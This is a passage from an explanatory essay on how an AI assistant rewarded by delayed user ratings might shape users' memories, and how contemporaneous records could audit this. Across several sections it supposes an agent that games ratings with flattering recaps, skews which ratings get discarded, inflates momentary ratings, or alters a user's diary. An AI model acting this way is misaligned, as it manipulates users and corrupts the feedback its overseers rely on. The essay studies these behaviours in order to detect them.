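Both philosophical accounts are hard to apply when nobody intended the influence. Susser and colleagues require someone to have meant to hide it. Noggle's account depends on what the manipulator believes is ideal for the other person, and it is unclear whether an assistant believes anything about how Ruth ought to feel. Other philosophers use objective ideals, which avoids the problem with Noggle's account. Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, defines manipulation as influencing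 people without regard for whether the method shows them good reasons. This definition fits an agent trained on ratings rather well, because the agent is rewarded for making Ruth feel better whether or not it gives her a good reason to.

### Is a kinder memory itself a benefit?

Even if the recap changes nothing about the laptop, it may leave Ruth with a more pleasant memory. Two good arguments support counting that as a benefit. The first is that remembering is part of life, so someone who looks back on a hard year with some pride has a better time remembering it than someone who looks back with bitterness.

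Memories also guide later choices. *The power of negative and positive episodic memories*, a review, gives the examples of returning to a restaurant and going on a second date. In the colonoscopy trial, the gentler ending also seemed to make patients somewhat more likely to return, so a kinder memory may have been good for their health. But a kinder memory could lead Ruth to buy another laptop with the same weak battery.

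The value of a pleasant memory depends on how often people think about the past. Suppose the recap changes Ruth's feelings from −3, the earlier value of a bad day, to +2, the value of a good one, whenever she thinks about her month, and she does this ten times over the next year for five minutes each. Five minutes is about a hundredth of an eight-hour working day, so she gains about 0.05 points each time and half a point in total. She lost ten points by choosing the light laptop. By contrast, someone who thinks about a divorce for an hour a day would gain more than 0.6 points every day from the same change in feeling. After a bereavement or divorce, making the memory less painful could be most of the help an assistant can give.

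But a company can't show that this benefit is real from the delayed rating. In the formula rating = 1 + 3b + m, suppose the recap comforts a user enough to raise the benefit b by 0.02, which adds 0.06 points to the rating. If the rating rises by 0.4, the other 0.34 comes from a change in recollection without a matching benefit. The company could count the whole change in recollection as a benefit, but then the recap would have raised b by 0.13, more than the 0.1 Omar gained from the battery advice. Any message that improved the rating through memory would then count as help, and the rating would measure how well the agent raises ratings.

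If the rating itself counted as proof of kinder memories, gaming it by manipulating the user, which Carroll and colleagues call *feedback tampering*, would be impossible by definition. To count kinder memories fairly, the company would need other evidence of them. For example, it could ask a random sample of users months later how they feel when the subject comes to mind, and ask the same of a comparison group that received no recap.

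### Learning to want less

A user can also become satisfied by wanting less. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* when people adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. After a month with her laptop, Ruth may say that she never needed a full day of battery life. Her contentment is real, and she would be sincere in giving a high rating.

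But people can also have good reasons to change what they want. A runner with a permanent knee injury may come to love swimming, and nobody should tell her that this is a mistake. Ruth may likewise have discovered that she prefers to stop work at three. One way to check is to offer her a free exchange for a laptop with a better battery. If she accepts at once, she had probably only resigned herself to the weak battery. If she declines, she may really prefer to stop at three, or she may just not want to move her files.

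The problem is more serious when someone else benefits from people accepting a bad situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the resemblance between manipulation and the Marxist idea of false consciousness, in which mistaken beliefs help keep workers exploited. An employee who asks an assistant about unpaid overtime might feel better if it helps her see the extra hours as proof of her dedication. She might then rate the assistant highly and never ask to be paid for them.

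### Four tests and where they fail

**Is the message true and complete?** This test rules out invented repairs and one-sided recaps. But a true and complete statement can still steer people. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die, although the two figures are equivalent. The test can also rule out kind omissions. A man who asks an assistant to help him remember his late father may not want every quarrel included, and leaving them out need not be manipulative.

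**Is the agent open about its purpose?** The assistant could tell Ruth, "I'm suggesting a more positive way to see this month, and messages like this tend to raise my ratings." That would let her discount the recap. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Nagging, for example, can be manipulative without being covert. A teenager who begs for a new phone every day hides nothing, and an assistant could wear users down the same way. The company may also be unable to disclose the agent's purpose, because even the designers of an AI system may not understand what it has learned to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) explores a different approach, an interface that discloses manipulation to users during the conversation.

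**Would the user endorse the influence if they knew about it?** Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people after a change whether they approve of it. Ruth could learn how training selected the recap and when the return period ends, then say whether she was glad to have received it. But the change itself can make people approve of it. Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist in the earlier example, would endorse his conversion. Asking beforehand avoids this problem but can rule out real help, because someone who has just lost a partner may say they never want to feel better.

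**Would the agent say the same if no rating followed?** This test addresses the worry about ratings most directly, and a company could run it by telling the agent that some users will never be asked for a rating. If the agent stops sending those users cheerful recaps, it is probably sending them to other users for the score. But training may have made recaps a habit in every conversation, in which case the agent would pass the test even though ratings had shaped its behaviour. A useful message can also fail the test. If the agent explains the battery setting only to users who will rate it, the explanation still helps those users, and the agent's fault is withholding it from everyone else.

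### Comfort without a score

A company can reduce the incentive to manipulate users without first defining manipulation. It could let the assistant comfort users but exclude from training any rating that follows such a conversation. The assistant could then help a grieving user without being rewarded for the user's later rating.

Discarding these ratings gives the agent a new way to game the average. In the earlier example, 100 users gave an average rating of 3.2, and 40 of them were dissatisfied. If the agent started consoling conversations with 20 of those 40, the company would discard their ratings, and the average of the remaining 80 would rise to 3.5. To prevent this, the company could discard ratings only when the user had brought up the subject, but an agent might learn to ask unhappy users questions that prompt them to bring it up.

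## Can records made at the time correct later recollection?

When Ruth gets the rating request on the thirtieth day, she has to rely mostly on her memory of the month, which the assistant may already have influenced. A *contemporaneous record*, a note, rating or measurement made when an event happened and before later events could influence it, could help her check that memory. With a note from each bad afternoon, she could see what a cheerful recap had left out.

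Feelings are harder to record than events such as a battery dying. Psychologists mainly record them by asking people during the day how they feel, or by asking them the next day how they felt.

### Asking in the moment or the next day

The public transport study used experience sampling, in which researchers typically signal people several times a day, often at random, and ask a few short questions about that moment. Health researchers usually call this ecological momentary assessment. People look back only a moment, so memory has little chance to distort their answers. If the timing is random and people answer nearly every prompt, their average answer is also a fair estimate for the whole period.

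People asked about their feelings at a given moment do not always report on that moment, though. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Stone, Schneider and Smyth, 2022) describes a small study in which interviewers phoned people at random times and asked which period they had considered when rating their feelings. After minimal training, 68% said they had focused on the moment before the call, compared with 98% after more thorough training.

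The method also takes a lot of time. In an example by Stone and colleagues, five two-minute surveys a day for two weeks take 140 minutes, and training and a final debriefing bring the total to about three hours. Each survey interrupts whatever the person is doing.

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues introduced a less demanding alternative, the *day reconstruction method*, in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). Participants recall what they did the previous day and how they felt during each activity. They rate twelve items, four positive and eight negative, from 0 to 6, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Because the method covers both time and feelings, it can show how long people spend doing things they dislike. Participants spent 11.5 waking hours a day on the activities they enjoyed least (work, housework and commuting), according to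 a University of Michigan press release, *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004).

The reports of 909 employed women closely matched established findings from experience sampling. This makes the method credible for describing groups, but it does not show that one woman's reconstruction matches what she would have said in the moment. Stone and colleagues cite studies in which peak and final moments biased people's recall of pain, tiredness or bad mood even on the same day. If Ruth reconstructed her day after discussing it with the assistant, the conversation might also affect her answers.

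### Holidays as people lived and remembered them

*Temporal Adjustments in the evaluation of events* (Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues, 1997) compared people's expectations, experiences and memories of a European tour, a Thanksgiving break and a three-week cycling trip in California. People expected to enjoy these events more than they did, and within days they remembered them as better than they had been. Among the cyclists, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Vacation*, only 5% expected to be disappointed, 61% said during the trip that they were, and as early as a week later only 11% remembered having been disappointed. Forgetting may not explain the whole drop, because a cyclist who reported disappointment on one wet afternoon could fairly say afterwards that the trip as a whole had not disappointed him.

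*What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) followed 41 students through a holiday. The students predicted how they would feel, then carried a handheld computer that prompted them at seven random times a day. They recalled the holiday a few days after it ended and again about four weeks later. In the fifth week, they said how much they would want to take the same holiday again.

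The students remembered more enjoyment than they had reported at the time, by over 0.6 standard deviations, and more unpleasant feelings, by over 0.5. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people forget the many neutral moments between the notable ones, so the whole holiday seems more intense. In *Misremembering Solitude*, which covered seven days of ordinary life, adults in the UK and Hong Kong also overestimated how happy, energetic, anxious and irritated they had been, but they accurately recalled how calm and lonely they had felt. Ruth might therefore remember the battery as more irritating than it was, and give the assistant a lower rating than her experience that month warranted.

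Wirtz and colleagues then put expected, momentary and remembered experience into one statistical model. Only remembered experience predicted the wish to repeat the holiday, although the momentary measure averaged dozens of answers and was much more reliable. Momentary experience still mattered indirectly, because it was closely related to what students remembered. Students' expectations also influenced their memories, even after accounting for their momentary experience. The sample was small, and the study did not test what the students later chose.

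A company that wants to know whether Ruth will ask the assistant for advice again may therefore learn more from her recollection than from a month of momentary ratings. For the same reason, an agent that improved only her recollection might keep her as a customer without serving her well, and she might not notice. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, propose that consumers' expectations, choices and memories agree with one another, so consumers miss what the experience itself could have taught them.

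### Why some gap is normal

Recalled feelings can differ from recorded ones even after a short wait and without an agent. In Warsinke, Spang and colleagues' (2024) *Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study*, 20 people watched one-minute videos in virtual-reality headsets. They rated some videos every ten seconds while watching and others once at the end. On a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), calm and pleasant videos averaged 5.63 during viewing and 6.80 afterwards. Calm but unpleasant ones averaged 4.71 during viewing and 3.52 afterwards.

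People forget little in a minute, so forgetting probably doesn't explain why their final ratings were more extreme. The two methods used different rating screens, which may account for some of the difference. People may also have based their final rating of each video on its most striking part. *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* points out that most studies compare a general rating of a period with the average of many momentary ratings, which are different quantities. Asking people to estimate the average of their momentary ratings would make the comparison fairer.

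An agent could widen the gap between what a user felt and what they remember feeling by changing how they interpret events. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, people often infer how they felt from what they now think of an event, and the gap grows as their view of the event changes. If the assistant persuades Ruth that the dead batteries gave her welcome breaks, she may later remember less frustration than she felt.

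### Missed prompts and the effect of being asked

Records made at the time have gaps too. Stone and colleagues report that people typically answer 70% to 85% of prompts, but rates vary widely between studies. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* combined 23 studies and found an average of 79%, but the rate in a new study would likely fall anywhere from 49% to 93%. Response rates also tend to drop over time. In Howard and Lamb's (2023) *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, 196 students answered 88.9% of prompts at the start and 70% at the end. Unannounced bonuses did not help, and students completed fewer surveys in the week after winning a gift card.

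Missing answers distort results most when people skip prompts for reasons related to what the researchers are measuring. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) analysed more than 25,000 observations from 592 people and could predict who would answer a given prompt, so people were not skipping prompts at random. Ruth's prompts should go to her phone, because if they appeared on her laptop, she could not answer any while the battery was dead, and the record would leave out her worst hours.

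Prompts can miss rare events even when users answer every one. Suppose Ruth works from nine to five, her battery dies at three on six days, and she gets two prompts at random times each working day. On each of those six days, the chance that at least one prompt arrives after the battery dies is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. On average, answers to the prompts would record fewer than three of the six failures, while a battery log would record all of them.

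Repeated questions can also change the answers. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the share of suspiciously fast responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys in a week. It also discusses *initial elevation*, in which people give higher ratings at the start of a study for no apparent reason. If Ruth did this when rating her frustration, her later ratings would be lower, and the laptop would seem to improve even if it had not.

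Asking people about an experience may also change it, an effect called measurement reactivity. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, participants became clearer about their emotions over time, regardless of how often the researchers prompted them. But *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Fatigue in Adults with Cerebral Palsy* found no sign that asking about fatigue changed it. Repeated questions about the battery might make Ruth pay more attention to it, so the prompts should ask about the laptop in general.

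### What a record can check

Different claims need different records:

| What the assistant tells Ruth | Record that could check it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I warned you that the battery might be weak." | The original conversation | Whether she understood the warning |
| "You mainly wanted a good screen." | Goals she wrote down before asking | Whether she has since changed her mind for good reasons |
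| "The battery let you down once or twice." | The laptop's battery log | Why it ran out |
| "You've enjoyed working on it." | Ratings from random moments | How much enjoyment matters to her compared with money and deadlines |
| "You'd have been worse off without me." | Nothing from her own month | What would have happened otherwise |

After hearing the advice, Ruth should also write down what she expects, because expectations can influence memory. If she writes that the battery should last on 19 days out of 20, and the log later shows 14, she can use her note to refute any claim that she had expected trouble all along.

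The last row describes the most important limit, since Ruth never used the cheaper laptop. A company could estimate the average benefit of the advice by randomly withholding it from some buyers and comparing the two groups' outcomes, but that would not show what the advice did for Ruth.

### A protocol for the laptop case

A company could combine these records to test whether its assistant influences recollection. It would need a few hundred volunteers, not every user:

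1. Before asking for advice, each buyer writes down what the laptop must do and ranks those needs. After the advice, the buyer writes down how well they expect the laptop to meet them.
2. Twice each working day, at random times, the buyer's phone asks, "How well is your laptop serving you right now?" The buyer answers from 0 to 10. At fifteen seconds each, forty prompts take ten minutes over the month.
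3. The laptop logs hours of use and battery failures, and the shop records returns and repairs.
4. On the thirtieth day, the buyer estimates their average answer to the phone question and the number of battery failures. Only then do they see the original conversation and rate the advice.
5. A random half of the buyers have no contact with the assistant between the time the outcome begins to show and the rating. They get any help they need from staff who have nothing to gain from the rating.

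The order in the fourth step matters because rereading the conversation before rating reminds buyers what the assistant promised, which could change what they recall about the month. Researchers similarly replay recordings to people who are rating an earlier conversation. In *CORAE*, Sack, Parreira and colleagues (2023) had 24 people discuss the causes of poverty in pairs, then watch the recording and continuously rate how their partner came across. These ratings were consistent with participants' overall impressions of the conversation. However, participants gave the ratings soon after talking, and a month-old conversation may be harder to relive.

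Suppose the buyers who had no contact with the assistant recall their month exactly as they recorded it. The invented figures below show two ways in which contact could lead to the same higher recollection:

| Group | Average recorded at the time | Average recalled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Contact, and the assistant improved the battery life | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Contact, and the assistant sent flattering recaps | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |

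The delayed ratings might be identical in the last two rows, in which case only the momentary record would show whether buyers had a better month or remembered the same month more favorably. The battery log provides a second check. If buyers in the last row had three failures on average but recalled two, while buyers without contact recalled all three, the recaps probably affected their memory of the failures too.

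In practice, the group without contact will probably show some gap of its own, so the company should subtract it:

influence on recollection = (recalled − recorded, with contact) − (recalled − recorded, without contact)

If the average gap between the rating recorded at the time and the later rating were 1.1 points for buyers who had contact with the assistant and 0.3 for those who didn't, the assistant's estimated influence would be 0.8 points. With 50 buyers in each group and a standard deviation of two points in individual gaps, that difference would be twice its standard error. The influence can also be harmless. If buyers without contact had a gap of 0.3 and those with contact had none, the assistant may have helped them remember more accurately.

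Real help can also create a gap between recorded and recalled ratings if it comes late in the month. Suppose the assistant's advice on settings raises Ruth's momentary ratings by two points on the last five of her twenty working days. Her recorded average rises by 0.5. If she judges the month largely by how it ended, her recalled average might rise by 1, leaving a gap of 0.5 even though the assistant never mentioned the past. A third group that got the assistant's help with problems but no messages about how their month had gone could help separate the effect of late help from the effect of the messages. If a gap appeared only among users who got those messages, that would suggest the messages caused it.

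The company could also use such an experiment to estimate *m*, the effect of recollection on the rating, by comparing the delayed ratings of buyers who had similar records but different contact with the assistant.

### How the protocol could fail

The record is of little use if the agent writes it. Ruth might have the assistant keep her diary for convenience, and it could summarise a bad afternoon as "finished the contract, battery a bit low". She might trust that entry more than a recap because it would look like her own note from the day. In the experiments with secretly altered records, witnesses often changed their answers to match the false version. Even if the agent doesn't write the entries, it could mislead her by choosing which ones to show her or what to store in its memory.

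If the company rewards momentary ratings, an agent could learn to raise those too, for example by sending Ruth a joke before each prompt or telling her that most people answer 8. If the company penalised the gap between recorded and recalled experience, the agent could close it by inflating the momentary ratings. The buyers in the table who received flattering recaps would then record 6.8 instead of 6.0, and their ratings would look the same as if the assistant had really improved their month. The battery log might expose this, since the battery would have failed as often as before.

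The company should therefore keep these ratings out of training. Even then, if it released whichever version had the smallest gap, it would favour versions that happen to inflate momentary ratings. The company could reduce this risk by changing the questions between audits and giving more weight to the battery log than to reported feelings.

The volunteers may not resemble other users. Stone and colleagues expect people who agree to experience sampling to be more motivated, more comfortable with technology and less busy than those who decline. A translator with a deadline may well refuse. Volunteers think about their laptop twice a day, which may help them remember the month better, so the assistant might influence their memory less than hers.

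A disagreement between two reports does not show which is right. Ruth may give her laptop a 3 because a client has just annoyed her, and later realise that the laptop had nothing to do with it. Momentary ratings also depend on what people are used to. Stone and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which some groups received more painful stimuli than others, yet the groups' average pain ratings did not differ because people rated each stimulus relative to the others they had felt. Someone used to a poor laptop might likewise give it a 6, the same score another buyer gives a much better one. Although the battery log can show how often the machine failed, no instrument can determine how much those failures should count in Ruth's judgment.

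### Who should keep the record?

The agent should not be able to change the record, and the company should not hold the only copy, since the company also benefits from high ratings. Ruth has the best claim to the original because it describes her working life. A log of her hours and the programs she uses could reveal who her clients are and when she was ill, and her conversation with the assistant might mention her debts.

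The BITE browser extension limits what leaves the user's device by storing the sites a user visits, the page titles and the times locally. At the second rating, it shows the user the exact period between the conversation and the later email, and asks whether to share the relevant browsing from that period. Users can agree once and refuse the next time. Still, one of the eight participants in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study called the research "a bit personal". The record was also incomplete, because the extension missed conversations that people had on their phones.

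Letting users choose what to share creates another bias. If people mostly withhold records of purchases that embarrassed them, successes will make up too large a share of the records the auditor sees. Asking for less information might reduce refusals. An auditor needs only Ruth's average momentary rating, the number of prompts she answered, her failure count and her answers on the thirtieth day to calculate the gap. Her phone and laptop could calculate the first three without sending the full log.

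The auditor would still need assurance that nobody had rewritten the entries. Each time Ruth made one, her phone could send the auditor a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry and a secret random number. The auditor could not read the entry from the code. If a dispute arose, Ruth could choose to reveal the entry and the number, and an altered entry would no longer match the code. She could still correct a mistake by adding a dated note and leaving the original in place.

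The auditor should be independent of the company and hold the list of who was in which group. The assistant could read the battery log when Ruth asked for help, because it might need the log to find the fault. It doesn't need her momentary ratings for that, and it could learn from them when she was unhappy and whether its last message had cheered her up.
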